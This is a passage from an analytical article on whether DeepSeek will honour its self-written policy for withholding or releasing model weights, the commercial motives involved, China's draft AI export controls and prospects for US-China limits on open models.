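Liu doubts whether companies will keep safety promises they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Guancha asks how DeepSeek will rate its next important model and how much of the assessment outsiders will see. Both have reason to be sceptical, since DeepSeek can change its policy at any time and no published rule penalises the company for ignoring it.

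DeepSeek has commercial reasons to withhold weights as well as to publish them. Open weights helped it attract users and researchers in 2025, when it was little known, but a company with one of the world's best models may earn more by keeping it private and charging for access. According to Stan, DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October from investors including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, who will presumably want a return. Its new policy is strictest for L3 models, which are also the ones it could sell most easily. DeepSeek may therefore keep that part of its promise, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had withheld a model for safety or for profit.

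The harder test is an L2 model that would be the world's strongest open release but could not compete with the best closed models. DeepSeek would gain attention by publishing it, and would lose that attention if it waited and Moonshot or Zhipu published first. If the committee held back such a model for months because of a specific risk, that would be much better evidence of restraint than the policy document.

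The Chinese government also has mixed aims. The commerce ministry presents its draft export controls as protection against misuse, saying that malicious-code tools could harm national and common security if non-state groups obtained them. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times also want to keep core technologies from leaving the country. Some of the proposed controls, such as the ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code, clearly address danger. Others depend on a model's size, its ranking or the data behind it, which matter at least as much for economic competition. Officials might approve a risky model because it spreads Chinese influence, or block a harmless one because foreign companies would benefit.

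A limit can still work when those who set it have selfish reasons for it. The American chip controls, for example, also protect a commercial and military lead. These motives help predict where a limit will hold. Cyberattacks look like the most promising case, because China has its own networks to protect and its companies gain little from giving criminals a better hacking tool. Restraint is less likely for general reasoning ability, which attracts users and is useful for almost everything.

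Neither the United States nor China is currently trying to hold back open models in general. The United States has encouraged its developers to publish since July 2025, and China proposes to license most open releases automatically. But China's commerce ministry said that the country wants to work with others on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. An agreement between the two countries would cover most developers near the frontier. The delay it gained would depend on how far behind them the best developer in any other country was.
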